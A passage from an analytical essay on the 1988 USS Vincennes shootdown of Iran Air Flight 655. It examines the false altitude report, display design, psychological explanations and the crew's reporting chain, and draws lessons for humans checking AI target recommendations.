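Whatever caused the false report, the displays made it hard to catch. An operator's character read-out listed altitude as one of eleven items, with no arrow or word to show whether the aircraft was climbing.

In the last minute before launch, the airliner was climbing about 30 feet per second. An operator who watched the read-out for two seconds would have seen an altitude above 12,000 feet change by only about 60 feet. To recognize the climb, he had to remember an earlier figure and compare it with a later one while also watching other tracks. One air controller described checking the altitude in separate looks, and remembered 9,000 feet on the third and 7,700 on the fourth. The 7,700 figure was wrong by more than 3,000 feet, but if he believed it, he had good reason to conclude that the aircraft was descending.

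The large screen displays did not show current altitude, so officers looking at them could see that the aircraft was getting closer but not that it was climbing, which would have been somewhat reassuring. One officer did notice it rising slowly at 8,000 to 9,000 feet, and he was the one who jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft.

This design made it slower and harder to check the altitude trend independently, at a moment when few people were likely to try. It does not explain the error by itself, because the read-out was correct and one look at the displayed 12,000 feet would have refuted a report of 7,800.

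Fogarty recommended that the Navy reassess the large screen so that it could show height directly. After visiting an Aegis mock-up at Wallops Island, Virginia, with Carlucci, Crowe wanted the Navy to examine adding "ascending" or "descending" to the large screen. More generally, he wanted it to look at separating crucial information from the rest so that the captain and his assistants did not have to keep shifting between displays. Crowe's proposal addressed the problem more directly, because officers shown only the height would still have had to work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

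The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Carlucci said the investigation would lead to changes in the devices that displayed information on approaching targets. This was only a plan, and Fogarty and Crowe had asked only for a study of the options. These statements don't establish whether or when the Navy later added altitude or an altitude trend to the large screens on its Aegis cruisers.

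Neither change would have required artificial intelligence. A computer that already has two successive altitudes can subtract one from the other and display "ascending." People who cite the altitude error as an argument for AI target recommendation therefore need to show what a recommendation would add to a clear display of the data. A recommendation might have helped, since a busy officer can ignore a word on a screen, though he could also have ignored the recommendation.

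### Did the false descent decide the matter?

Crist wrote that reports of a descent had a "direct bearing on the decision to fire" and that the last one "may have been pivotal." Crowe thought it unlikely that this one item had determined the decision. He pointed out that the false reports came very late and that Rogers had described the aircraft's altitude as one piece of information among many. Rogers had also received permission to fire well before he heard the reports.

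Crowe also argued that the true height did not guarantee the ship's safety, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles could still have attacked within that distance. This was geometrically possible. Descending to sea level over 9 miles would have required a dive of roughly 13 degrees, losing about 1,450 feet per mile.

His point about one piece among many is weaker, because the pieces were not independent. Rogers listed sixteen indicators that had led him to treat the aircraft as hostile. They included the reported descent, a reported altitude lower than airliners usually flew, and an apparent move into an attack position. The report of a descent would have strengthened that last impression. A single wrong number could therefore have counted two or three times in his judgment.

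Crowe also asked whether Rogers would have fired without the report of a descent, when he should have asked whether Rogers would have fired after a correct report that the aircraft was climbing through 12,000 feet. Rogers may well have fired with no report of a descent, but a report of a climb would have been evidence against an attack. Fogarty called altitude "one of the most useful indicators" for establishing that an aircraft had no hostile intent. Rogers had already held his fire at 20 miles when the lack of radar emissions gave him a reason to doubt the threat, so he might have held it again.

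Crist's "may have been" therefore fits the evidence better than Crowe's "unlikely." Still, a correct report would have given Rogers little extra time. When he turned the key, the airliner was less than 20 seconds from the 10-mile point at which his missiles would start to lose effectiveness.

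## Scenario fulfillment and the claim that machines would avoid it

Nothing on the ship's displays matched the reports of a descent, so Fogarty and Crist looked for a psychological cause. They settled on "scenario fulfillment," in which people unconsciously distort incoming data to fit a situation they already believe in. Psychologists discussed the idea in Congress that autumn. It later became an argument for autonomous weapons, on the grounds that machines have no fear that could distort their interpretation of data.

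### A tentative suggestion and what became of it

The idea of scenario fulfillment came from two Navy specialists, a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They reached Bahrain after the hearings had closed on 19 July, so the officers under investigation could not question them at the hearings. Fogarty asked them whether the situation in the combat information center had affected the crew's ability to perceive and relay its data. He signed his report on 28 July, which gave them at most nine days to answer.

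In his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense report, Crist quoted two hedged sentences from the specialists, who had arrived late. They wrote that scenario fulfillment could apply to the case, and that "the mind may reject incongruent data" and favor misperceptions that keep its picture consistent.

Fogarty was as cautious as they were when he wrote about the crew in general, but he also applied scenario fulfillment to the tactical information coordinator, who he wrote appeared to have distorted the flow of data "in an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario." A week later, Crist went further and called the psychological account the most reasonable explanation. Crowe, who reviewed the file last, was less satisfied and wrote that the inquiry had failed to reconcile the belief that the aircraft was descending with the recorded data.

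Newspapers dropped the medical team's "could" and "may" before the public had seen any of this. On 4 August 1988, The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* relayed press reports that the inquiry had found that the stress of first combat caused the shootdown, though Fogarty had not written that. Much later, Utne Reader's *How Missed Details Led to the USS Vincennes Incident* also omitted the hedges when it introduced a book excerpt by Viki McCabe as a case in which "expectancy bias," the tendency to see what one expects to see, had helped lead to disaster.

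### The proposed process

Scenario fulfillment starts with an expectation formed before the event. The crew had heard warnings of an Iranian attack over the holiday weekend, knew that F-14s had moved to Bandar Abbas, and were already in a gun battle. Part of their expectation came through official channels. *Shoot, Don't Shoot* (Maclean, 2017) draws on the intelligence summary given to the crew to show some pitfalls of using intelligence in tactical decisions.

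Next, a cue seems to confirm the belief, as the military transponder code did on Vincennes. People then fit new information to what they believe. They may stop looking for contrary facts, or notice one and explain it away, as the anti-air coordinator did when he reasoned that a fighter could also send a civilian code. In the extreme case, they misread a plain number. Fogarty and Crist needed the extreme case for their explanation, because the coordinator's console showed the altitude rising while he reported it falling.

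The crew misjudged the aircraft's course as well as its altitude. The air-warfare adviser remembered it veering toward Montgomery after Rogers ordered a fire-control radar onto it at about 20 miles, but the ship's data put its course at 210 or 211 degrees from then on. Confusing range with altitude can't explain that error. The adviser might well have seen an attack run because he expected one. A simpler possibility is that the aircraft's bearing from the ship, which shifted from 024 degrees at 28 miles to 010 degrees at launch, could have looked like a turn to an officer glancing at a map.

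### What the crew's memories can show

The number of men who remembered a descent mostly shows that the idea spread. It is weaker evidence for scenario fulfillment than it seems, because it doesn't show how many of them reached the idea independently or how many believed it before the ship fired.

The radio warnings are better evidence, because the ship recorded them as the crew spoke. The altitudes the crew gave were correct and rising. Yet the operator on the military distress frequency later remembered the aircraft descending, and the operator on the international one remembered an altitude thousands of feet too low.

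The correct readings continued after the crew had labeled the aircraft an F-14. Two of the warnings that gave an altitude on the military frequency also called it a fighter. Believing the aircraft was a fighter did not by itself stop trained operators from reading its altitude correctly. Either these two men's perceptions were distorted in the last minute or so before launch, or the error entered their memories afterward.

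The crew had three days to compare recollections before Fogarty's team began its interviews on 6 July. At 1630 UTC on the day of the shootdown, less than ten hours after it, the ship's message to headquarters reported the figure of 7,800 feet and descending. The crew member who wrote the ship's reports also remembered hearing of a descent. Even so, the accounts differed. One operator said he had announced the falling altitude on net 12, another of the internal voice circuits, but the man on the international distress frequency did not recall hearing any such report there.

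The tactical information coordinator is a harder case because he himself said that he had reported a falling altitude. Scenario fulfillment remains a plausible explanation of his error, as does a simple misreading. The evidence that scenario fulfillment explains what a dozen men perceived is much weaker.

### The psychologists' testimony

The House Armed Services Committee, chaired by Les Aspin, held a hearing on the psychology of the shootdown on 6 October 1988, which the American Psychological Association helped arrange. According to Silver, Daly and Styles (1988), in *COSSA Washington Update*, a newsletter for social scientists, Richard Nisbett of the University of Michigan thought the judgment that the airliner was descending was the most striking error described in the Pentagon's findings. Nisbett understood the inquiry to be blaming expectations of an attack, and he told the committee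 that this explanation was "certainly consistent with psychological research on judgment." His wording was careful, since an explanation can be consistent with research and still be wrong about a particular case.

Another member of the panel cited as a parallel a 1949 experiment in which Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people brief flashes of playing cards, some printed in the wrong color. People shown a black jack of diamonds still called it the jack of diamonds and did not notice anything odd. *Gary Klein on confirmation bias in heuristics and biases research* (Collins, 2018) reproduces an account of this testimony from the psychologist Gary Klein's book *Sources of Power*.

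The experiment shows that expectation can change what people think they see. But its subjects got only a brief glimpse, while the coordinator could look again at the read-out, which stayed on his console. Nobody knows whether he took only hurried glances, which would make the comparison fair, or watched the number for several seconds, which would make it much less convincing.

Other testimony concerned the group more than the individual. Robert Helmreich of the University of Texas pointed to failures in how the crew coordinated and passed information along. Squires (1988), in *Peril for Pilots*, quotes him as saying that a crew with more training under high stress might have "stopped and examined the links in the chain." Nisbett similarly said that under stress "people may treat other people's judgments as fact." His explanation fits the evidence from Vincennes better than the card experiment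 does, because it requires only one man to get the altitude wrong and the rest to believe him.

The hearing also turned into an argument about research money. According to Silver and colleagues, Paul Slovic of the University of Oregon complained that the military made little use of what psychologists already knew about decisions under stress and seemed unwilling to fund more research. Stephen Zornetzer of the Office of Naval Research replied that every branch of the military understood the importance of human factors in combat.

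### Klein's defense of the crew

Klein, who studies how experienced people make difficult decisions on the job, thought the talk of bias was mostly wrong. In *Naturalistic Decision Making*, Klein (1993) called the expectancy explanation "dramatic" but unsupported by the data. He thinks experienced people often make such decisions by building a story that accounts for the cues they have.

From Rogers's perspective, it was easy to build a story in which the aircraft was hostile. It had ignored the radio, was off the centerline of the corridor, and had left at an unscheduled time in the middle of a battle. It had also apparently sent a military code and was reportedly descending. The airliner story did not explain why controllers would send passengers into a gunfight or why the pilot would not answer.

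Klein blamed the altitude error mainly on the equipment. By some estimates, an operator had to stare at the character read-out for five to ten seconds to see a trend, while listening to a different voice channel in each ear and to loudspeakers in the room. Klein also doubted that a correct trend would have saved the airliner, because a real attacker might have kept climbing until it was well inside the range of the ship's defenses. He thought the crew needed better information more than extra time.

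This defense counts the reported descent among the cues that made the hostile story fit, but the descent is itself the mistake that needs explaining. Without it, the hostile story is still coherent, though less so. A display that makes a trend hard to see explains why operators might report no trend, but not why one of them reported the opposite trend.

*Sources of Power* contains a sharper objection, which Collins quotes. Between 2 June and 2 July 1988, American forces in the Gulf challenged aircraft 150 times. Iranian military aircraft received 83 percent of those challenges and commercial aircraft 1.3 percent. A theory of bias does not explain much if it can explain either outcome, and Klein argued that the same psychologists would have accused Rogers of ignoring the odds if he had held his fire and an F-14 had hit the ship.

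That is a good objection to using bias to explain the decision to fire, but a weaker one to using bias to explain the altitude report. The report would have been just as wrong if the steadily climbing aircraft had been a real F-14.

Collins has good reason to doubt that the percentages should be based on challenges. The Navy challenged only about two commercial flights that month, out of more than a thousand a week. Challenges went mostly to aircraft that already looked suspicious, so they are a poor guide to what was in the air. A better comparison would be departures from Bandar Abbas at that time of the morning. With a daily F-14 patrol and a single scheduled airliner, someone who knew the schedule and remembered that airliners run late might have judged the two about equally likely.

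Klein also allows for something close to scenario fulfillment. He cites the researcher Marvin Cohen, who argued in 1991 that it is sensible to explain away a fact or two that don't fit, but that people under stress may lose track of how many they have explained away. On Vincennes, the crew explained away the civilian code, and Rogers explained away the missing radar emissions. Each step was reasonable and didn't require anyone to misread a number, but nobody kept track of how many facts had been explained away.

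### One report heard four times

A crew can also talk itself into a false belief without distorting any evidence, if its members count some of it more than once. The numbers below are invented to show how this works and are not estimates for 3 July.

Suppose an officer thinks an aircraft is 20 times as likely to be an airliner as a fighter. He then hears a report that is five times as likely to come in if the aircraft is a fighter as if it is an airliner. To update his odds, he divides 20 by 5, which leaves 4 to 1 for an airliner. He should be less sure than before but still think it is an airliner.

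Suppose four people give him this report, and all four got it from the same console. He still has only one piece of evidence. If he treats it as four independent pieces, he divides by five four times, or by 625 in total.

| Times he counts the report | Resulting odds | Chance that it is an airliner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 1 for an airliner | 95% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 for an airliner | 80% |
| 2 | 1.25 to 1 for a fighter | 44% |
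| 3 | 6.25 to 1 for a fighter | 14% |
| 4 | about 31 to 1 for a fighter | 3% |

He ends up almost certain that the aircraft is a fighter, on evidence that should have left him favoring an airliner. He got there by mistaking repetition for confirmation, not because anyone lied to him or misread anything. Nisbett warned of this mistake when he spoke of treating other people's judgments as fact.

Querying the aircraft's transponder again, as the tactical information coordinator did when he received only a civilian code, would have provided new evidence. In the example, such a reply should shift the odds back toward an airliner, by an amount that depends on how often fighters send civilian codes.

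But careful counting might not have saved Flight 655. With even starting odds, which the traffic at Bandar Abbas might have justified, a single report of this strength already gives odds of 5 to 1 that the aircraft was a fighter.

### Arkin's argument for robots

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who wrote *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), has argued that autonomous robots could avoid scenario fulfillment, in which people under stress use new information in ways that fit what they already believe. He gives the Vincennes as an example, citing work the political scientist Scott Sagan published in 1991.

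The Aegis tapes give some support to the claim that machines would avoid scenario fulfillment. The system kept recording the airliner's climb despite the noise, the gunfire, the ship's hard turn and the crew's fears. If scenario fulfillment means misreading a number, machines can avoid it.

But Aegis only measured the altitude, so the case contains no example of a machine judging well what an aircraft is or what its pilot intends. The argument also depends on scenario fulfillment being the correct explanation. If the coordinator mixed up two figures on a crowded read-out, a clearer display would have fixed the problem and left people in charge.

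One real advantage of an uncrewed ship would have been that it could let the aircraft come closer without risking lives aboard. It would have had this advantage even if it had interpreted the data no better than Rogers's crew did.

Arkin's research group has also worked on an "ethical governor," software that keeps a robot's behavior within preset rules. Fogarty concluded that, on the information Rogers received, firing on the aircraft was within the rules of engagement, so a governor that received the same information (an F-14, descending, not answering) would probably have permitted the shot too.

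### Where a machine gets its expectations

One reply to Arkin is that training on examples also builds expectations into software, because the software learns how common each kind of object was in its data. Suppose a developer trained a classifier on those 150 challenges, of which about 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to commercial ones. If the classifier learned those proportions, its starting odds would be roughly 62 to 1 in favor of a military aircraft. Evidence favoring an airliner by 10 to 1 would only reduce those odds to about 6 to 1.

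A classifier trained on all the traffic over the Gulf would probably start with the opposite bias. Fear would affect neither classifier, and each could be accurate on its own kind of data, but they would still classify the same aircraft differently.

Arkin's side can fairly answer that a machine's expectations are easier to inspect than a sailor's. Engineers can test for them before deploying the system and correct for them if they know the real mix of aircraft, but that mix is hard to know in a fight. On 3 July a gun battle had just begun, and the Americans did not know whether Iran would send aircraft to join it. A correction based on the previous month's traffic could have been badly wrong, and someone would have had to decide whether to use it.

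People also choose what goes into such a system and which answers count as correct. For example, somebody would have had to decide whether the July 4 warning should make the software more suspicious. A less obvious problem is that the people who label the training data may share the crew's mistaken belief. At 1445 UTC, hours after Vincennes first reported shooting down an F-14, the force commander's staff still described the aircraft as a probable F-14, although they noted in the same message that Flight 655 was overdue at Dubai. Vincennes again reported it as an F-14 at 1630. A developer who trained a model on those reports would have taught it to classify a climbing aircraft with a civilian code as a fighter.

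People discovered this error because an airliner with 290 people aboard was missing. If the ship had shot down a military transport instead, the wrong label might well have stayed in the data.

### When the recommendation supplies the scenario

Even a system with no such faults in its data can cause trouble once people rely on it. On Vincennes, a man reading a panel gave the cue that seemed to confirm an attack. Software that displayed "probable F-14" on the captain's screen at 0650 could have had the same effect, and the crew might have questioned it less. Silver and colleagues reported that Richard Pew, a psychologist at the research firm BBN, warned the 1988 hearing that operators tend "to regard the computer's recommendation as more authoritative than is warranted." Later experiments have tested this tendency.

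The problem gets worse if the software treats the crew's own entries as new evidence. Suppose an operator sees the recommendation and types "F-14" beside the track. The program's confidence goes up, and the crew may take the higher figure as confirmation, even though the original reading has just been counted at least twice. If other ships receive the label and send it back, the reading would be counted again, with the same effect as the four reports in the table.

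Software could handle this better than people on a crowded voice circuit, because it can store the source of every claim and count each reading only once. Designers would have to build that in and show the crew how many separate readings supported a recommendation. On 3 July, such a display would have shown that the F-14 label was based on a military code received only once, while a civilian code was received repeatedly.

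## The captain's reliance on his combat information center

Nobody on Vincennes kept track of how many separate readings supported the F-14 label, and Captain Rogers could not easily have done so himself. He relied on spoken reports for the air picture. He told the inquiry that he did not usually use his own character read-out because the operators were better trained to read one. General Crist wrote in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense report that Rogers kept his large screen and his selected track on the Iranian boats, which would mean that his read-out showed data for a boat rather than the aircraft.

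Rogers considered the boats a more immediate threat than the aircraft, which he left to his air-warfare adviser. The boats were faster and more maneuverable than his ship, and he expected them to attack in a group and rake its upper decks with gunfire and rockets.

### From the console to the captain

Under Rogers's arrangement, a reading was supposed to pass through two officers before it reached him. The anti-air coordinator would collect what the operators saw and give the adviser the important information, and the adviser would make a recommendation to Rogers.

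On 3 July the operators mostly bypassed the anti-air coordinator by speaking on net 15, the circuit for senior officers. Under the ship's doctrine, the tactical information coordinator belonged on that circuit and the identification supervisor did not, but the supervisor used it to announce the military code to "all stations." The operators also didn't always follow the standard procedure for calling one another. A listener on a crowded circuit could easily have lost track of who had said what, or mistaken two reports from one console for reports from two consoles.

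The false report of a descent also went out on net 15. The tactical information coordinator spoke up in every gap he could find, because he worried that the officers were "forgetting about the guy coming in" while they fought the boats. Toward the end he was reportedly yelling. The adviser passed the report on to Rogers, and Crist complained that the adviser had presented it "as a fact."

The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," meaning operators he had worked with and found reliable. Rogers relied on the adviser in much the same way, and testified that his confidence in the adviser had confirmed for him that the aircraft was a threat.

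Crist wrote that a quick look at the read-out directly in front of the adviser would have shown the aircraft climbing. That is true only if the adviser had selected the airliner's track, and the Navy could not recover the data from his console. If he had selected something else, he would have had to call up the airliner first, which would have been a small task but more than the quick look Crist described.

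### How Rogers changed the watch

The Navy pulled Vincennes out of a fleet exercise on 20 April 1988, and the ship sailed for the Gulf five days later. Rogers expected to run air defense for the whole American force there. On the way across the Pacific he met with his second-in-command and two department heads, the combat systems officer and the operations officer. He decided that the two department heads would share the job of air-warfare adviser, working from a console beside his own.

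The plan sensibly assigned the tactical action officer to fight surface targets, steer the ship and monitor the internal voice circuits, and the adviser to direct the air picture and warn the captain of threats. But the adviser also spoke for the ship on the radio to the admiral, and had to describe the boats as well as the aircraft. Fogarty concluded that these combined duties had reduced the adviser's ability to judge independently what the aircraft was and what it was doing.

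The adviser on duty on 3 July had served aboard for five years and was fully qualified as an anti-air coordinator. The officer serving as coordinator had learned the role on the job and had not finished the Navy's formal qualification, though Rogers had certified him.

According to Fogarty, who drew on the Navy's medical specialists, the tactical information coordinator saw an inexperienced, weak leader in the post and began to act as a leader himself, and the others accepted his reports. His concern that the officers would forget the aircraft was reasonable, but the people who should have been checking his readings were now following him.

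The crew had practiced with the new arrangement in an exercise near the Philippines on 9 May, when they had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft from ordinary air traffic. They did this mainly with Mode IV, an encrypted transponder code that identifies friendly military aircraft. Neither airliners nor Iranian fighters send this code, so the exercise didn't test how well the arrangement worked for telling them apart, which the crew had to do on 3 July. Because the ship left in a hurry, it also missed two exercises that normally prepared crews for the Gulf.

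Crist called the reorganization a sound tactical decision and thought Rogers could not reasonably have foreseen that it would weaken the air-defense team. That judgment is generous, since Rogers knew he was moving his best air-defense officer and had certified the replacement himself. Fogarty judged the ship's battle doctrine sound but recommended strengthening the anti-air coordinator's position and taking the adviser off the radio. He also recommended that Rogers write any changes made for the Gulf into the doctrine, which suggests Rogers had not fully done so.

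### Command by negation

Rogers ran the combat information center by "command by negation," a practice in which subordinates act on their own judgment and keep the captain informed, and their actions stand unless he objects. This makes sense when events move too quickly for one person to approve everything. But a captain can only object if he has a reason to, and on 3 July nearly everything Rogers knew about the aircraft came from the people he might have needed to overrule. Crist thought the practice had made Rogers even more dependent on the adviser.

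Rogers used his own judgment in deciding to shoot. He turned the firing key himself, and he had earlier held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, despite a request to engage.

Rogers had full control over whether to fire but much less over how the aircraft was identified, because the crew did not need his approval to call it an F-14. One operator announced the identification, another typed it on the screen, and it stood because nobody overruled it. According to Crist, the adviser's first report to Rogers about the aircraft was that an F-14 was approaching and not answering.

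### Where someone could have checked

The crews of the Vincennes and the ships around it had at least ten chances to make an independent check, which means looking at the source data instead of repeating what someone else has said about it.

| Who could have checked | What they could have used | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Identification supervisor | A new query aimed at the aircraft itself | He left the query gate over the airfield |
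| Tactical information coordinator | A new query and his own read-out | He queried again and got only a civilian code, but kept the F-14 label; he later reported a descent that his read-out did not show |
| Anti-air coordinator | His read-out and his authority over the operators | He was inexperienced, believed the military code and spent the last minute struggling with the firing sequence |
| Air-warfare adviser | The read-out at his console | He was also handling the radio and trusted the operators |
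| Officer who suggested a commercial flight | The aircraft's rising altitude | He noticed it and spoke up, but nobody followed up |
| Tactical action officer | His console and the voice circuits | He was running the gun battle and maneuvering the ship |
| Captain | His own console | He was watching the boats and relied on the adviser |
| Crew of USS Sides | Their own radar and transponder queries | Some recognized a civil flight, but Vincennes did not get their assessment |
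| Radar plane from the carrier Forrestal | Its own radar | It never detected the airliner |
| Admiral's staff in Bahrain | The data link and airline schedules | The link was not working, and the schedules were in another office |

The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" came closest to preventing the shootdown, but he gave his conclusion without the evidence for it. If he had said that the aircraft was climbing, the men around him would have had a specific fact to check. Rogers acknowledged the warning by raising his hand but didn't assign anyone to check it. At about the same time, the adviser was telling Bahrain that the aircraft was an F-14, and the inquiry's timeline doesn't show anyone passing on the officer's doubt.

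A track on a shared display can be mistaken for independent confirmation. The radar plane joined the data link about two minutes after the airliner took off. The link showed its crew track 4131, which other ships had supplied, but the plane's own sensors never detected the airliner. Forrestal also told Vincennes that it held the track, but it is unclear from the timeline whether Forrestal had detected the airliner itself or was seeing it through the link.

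### The admiral's approval

The captain of the Vincennes did not strictly need Rear Admiral Less's permission. The rules of engagement let a commander on the scene declare a force hostile if he had to act at once and had no time to consult his superiors. Asking Less therefore added a safeguard, and Less might have been able to think more calmly because he was aboard his flagship at a pier in Bahrain.

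The admiral had very little information to consider. The data link was the only part of his flagship's main communications equipment that was not working, so he depended on the radio. The adviser who briefed him by radio was also briefing Captain Rogers. Both men therefore judged the threat largely on what the adviser told them, which he had heard from the operators.

Less said he agreed because Vincennes had identified an F-14, the aircraft was inbound, and he had told the ship to warn it. The warning was a sensible condition, but it could not test the identification, because a pilot who wasn't listening would not respond whatever he was flying.

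Fogarty concluded that Less had been right to agree, given what he knew, and named confidence in Rogers and in the capability of Aegis among the reasons for Less's decision. The second reason is weak. Aegis had the correct altitude and transponder code, but Less received none of that data. His confidence in the system made him more willing to believe a spoken report that its records contradicted.

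### The comparison with USS Sides

Commander David Carlson, the captain of the frigate Sides, judged that the same airliner was not a threat. He cited its course, its lack of radar emissions, an F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and past experience. At about 0653 he noted its altitude as 11,000 feet and turned his attention to the Iranian P-3. He had heard Vincennes identify the aircraft as an F-14, but according to the U.S. Naval Institute account, he thought it had not behaved like a combat aircraft.

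Another man on Sides queried the aircraft's transponder, read a civilian code and concluded that it was a "Haj" flight, the ships' nickname for the regular service that Flight 655 flew. A shipmate remembered that the two of them had told the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. An observer on the ship described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft.

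The reporting chain on Sides failed too, which people who hold it up as the ship that got it right tend to miss. Carlson did not learn until minutes after the shootdown that his own specialists had correctly identified the airliner's transponder signal. He reached a better judgment than Rogers without the most useful fact his crew had found. The inquiry's timeline records no call from Sides disputing the F-14 label. Sides did broadcast a warning that included the civilian code, but addressed it to the aircraft.

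The two captains also faced different questions, because only Vincennes was in a gun battle and in the aircraft's path. Carlson could tell from the aircraft's course that it was unlikely to attack Sides, but an F-14 on its way to attack Vincennes would have passed Sides in the same way. His other reasons applied to both ships. Rogers also knew about the missing emissions, but intelligence about modified Iranian aircraft made him take an F-14's ability to attack ships more seriously.

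The crew of Sides had allowed for the possibility of an attack. Soon after the aircraft took off, the ship's tactical action officer ordered a fire-control radar onto it, and the crew reported over the data link that Sides had weapons on the target. They kept the option of shooting while their captain formed his own view of the track.

The evidence of what the men on Sides thought also rests largely on memory. The inquiry had the ship's logs and a tape from its voice recorder but no data tapes, and the witnesses testified after learning that the aircraft was an airliner. Carlson later publicly criticized Vincennes. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reported his claim that other officers in the area knew the cruiser for its aggressiveness. Before he published that criticism, he had told the inquiry that he judged the aircraft not to be a threat,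 so he is unlikely to have invented that judgment to support his argument.

The comparison shows that a captain could hear "F-14" on the radio without concluding that the aircraft was attacking. Carlson might still have fired in Rogers's position, and the comparison cannot establish that a simpler ship produces better judgment.

### Was the reliance reasonable?

Admiral Crowe thought Rogers's reliance on his combat information center was unavoidable. He wrote that nobody can double-check every piece of data during battle, and that watch teams "train as a unit and function as a unit." By Fogarty's count, Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He was fighting the boats throughout and could not have read every console himself while commanding the ship.

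Crist agreed with Crowe about the captain but not about the adviser, whose performance, he wrote, "leaves room for question." Rogers had picked this officer to evaluate the air threat, a job that required more than relaying what the operators said. Crist thought the increasingly frantic tone of the last reports should have made the adviser want to look for himself. He also noted that the adviser had accepted the F-14 identification early, influenced by the holiday warning and the recent arrival of F-14s at Bandar Abbas, and so was ready to believe an attack was coming.

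The two endorsements differ less than they seem to. Crowe also wrote that the adviser or the anti-air coordinator should confirm important reports, especially ones that change the situation just as the captain is about to fire, such as a report of falling altitude. This answers his own objection that a crew can't check everything, because the crew would need to check only the few reports that could affect the decision to fire.

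The adviser had found his operators reliable in exercises, but Vincennes had never been in combat before that morning. In August 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* described a young command-center crew and cited a complaint from the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, that operational tests of Aegis had not put operators under realistic stress. The crew had drilled for a hostile aircraft approaching among commercial flights, but never while under attack. Good performance in drills was a reason to trust these men in general, but much weaker evidence that they would read a number correctly while the ship was firing its guns and heeling over in a hard turn.

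Rogers's reliance on his adviser was reasonable in the moment, since he had no practical way to do the adviser's job as well as his own. The adviser's failure to check is harder to excuse, because the air picture was his main responsibility and the last report contradicted the climb shown by the altitudes in the ship's own warnings. But Rogers was responsible for the arrangement that overloaded the adviser, which also gave the adviser a backup officer too inexperienced for the role.

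### Several approvals of one report

Requiring a person to approve an AI system's recommendation is often meant to catch the system's mistakes. Whether adding more approvers improves safety depends on what they look at.

Suppose a recommendation is wrong, and each person who examines the source data has an even chance of noticing, regardless of whether the others do. These odds are invented.

| What three approvers do | Chance that the error gets through |
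|---|---|
| All three examine the data separately | 1 in 8 |
| One examines it and the other two accept that person's word | 1 in 2 |
| None of them examines it | Certain |

On the Vincennes, the adviser, the captain and the admiral all accepted that the aircraft was an F-14. A log of the decision would show three approvals whether or not any of them had checked the identification, and there is no evidence that any of them compared it with the transponder data.

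The first row is also optimistic for an AI system, because three people can look at the same screen and make the same mistake. If the software has attached a code to the wrong aircraft, everyone who opens that track will see the wrong code. At least one of them needs to see the original sensor reading and its source to catch the error. An approver who sees only "probable F-14" and a confidence score is in much the same position as Less was.

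People who approve a shot also need time and the authority to stop it. In the Vincennes shootdown, no one person had everything needed. Rear Admiral Less had the authority but no data. The officer who suspected the aircraft was an airliner had the data but could not stop the shot. The adviser had a console and could speak directly to the captain, but he had too many other duties. Adding a fourth approver with the same limitations would have changed little.

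Crowe's proposal would also work well for an AI aid. Before a commander fires, one person with no other task could check the source data behind any late report that makes firing more likely. On 3 July that person would have had about 20 seconds to look up the one altitude needed.

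## Was it an automation failure or a human and organizational one?

Fogarty concluded that the combat system had worked and that people had passed wrong information to the captain, but he held nobody culpable. Critics have since blamed the design of the consoles, Captain Rogers's conduct, the ship's whole system of people and machines, and the way the Navy bought its software.

### The official view

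In the U.S. Department of Defense report, Fogarty wrote that Aegis had "functioned as designed" and that a captain who used its data as his only source "might not have engaged." His first claim has good support. The Aegis program office told the inquiry that the ship's recordings were as good as any its analysts had worked with, and maintenance records showed no significant fault in the system.

A routine check in July found one defect, a loss of power in part of the antenna that queried transponders. As a result, the ship could occasionally have picked up stray replies from directions where the antenna was not pointed. The inquiry judged the effect insignificant, and Fogarty's explanation of the false military code does not depend on the defect.

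We can only guess what a captain would have done with the computer's data alone, and Fogarty worded his own answer as a guess. Such a captain would have known that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code. But he would also have seen an assumed enemy coming straight at him, and he would not have heard the officer who called out that it might be an airliner.

In his endorsement, Crowe shifted the explanation from the crew and the equipment to six problems that Rogers could not control, including the gun battle, the unanswered warnings and the shortage of time. He called these the "villains of the piece." He added that an Aegis ship close to an airfield loses much of the warning time its long-range radar normally provides, and he blamed that on geography. On this reading, the crew made errors, but these had little effect on the outcome.

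When the first findings leaked, Time reported in August 1988 that some critics in Washington suspected the Navy of blaming the crew to protect Aegis, which defended its 14 carrier battle groups. The Navy certainly had a motive, but the recordings support its account of the radar and the computers. The suspicion therefore applies more to the questions investigators chose not to ask about how those systems were designed.

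### Buttons and screens

The tapes recorded the crew's button presses during the firing sequence. The missile operator requested a guidance radar 23 times in less than two minutes, and each request failed because the anti-air coordinator had not finished authorizing a weapon.

The coordinator had started correctly by pressing "assign." The console then displayed "select weapon." He pressed "engage," then "assign," then "engage" three more times, and the same message reappeared each time. He should have pressed "standard missile," the name of the weapon.

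An officer who is about to shoot might easily think that "engage" is the right answer to "select weapon." But this officer had not finished his formal qualification, and the tapes can't show whether his wrong presses came from a confusing panel or a lack of practice. The wrong presses did not cause the shootdown, since nearly all of them came before Rogers had decided to fire. They mainly kept the coordinator busy when he could have been checking the aircraft's altitude.

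The designers had put safeguards on the launch procedure, and the software blocked improper steps toward a launch more than two dozen times. But an operator could attach any label of up to 24 characters to a track, and nothing stopped him from typing "F-14" beside an aircraft for which the system held only a civilian code.

The map display may have misled the officers as well. The air-warfare adviser's screen showed the 20-mile-wide airway to Dubai as a single line, and one of Rogers's reasons for suspicion was the aircraft's distance from the centerline. A screen that showed both edges would have made it obvious that the aircraft was well inside the airway. That might not have reassured Rogers, because in his experience airliners flew right on the centerline.

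Even Crowe, who agreed that Aegis had performed as designed, asked for "additional human engineering" on its displays. His request suggests that he didn't think the existing ones were good enough for a fight like this one.

### The captain's conduct

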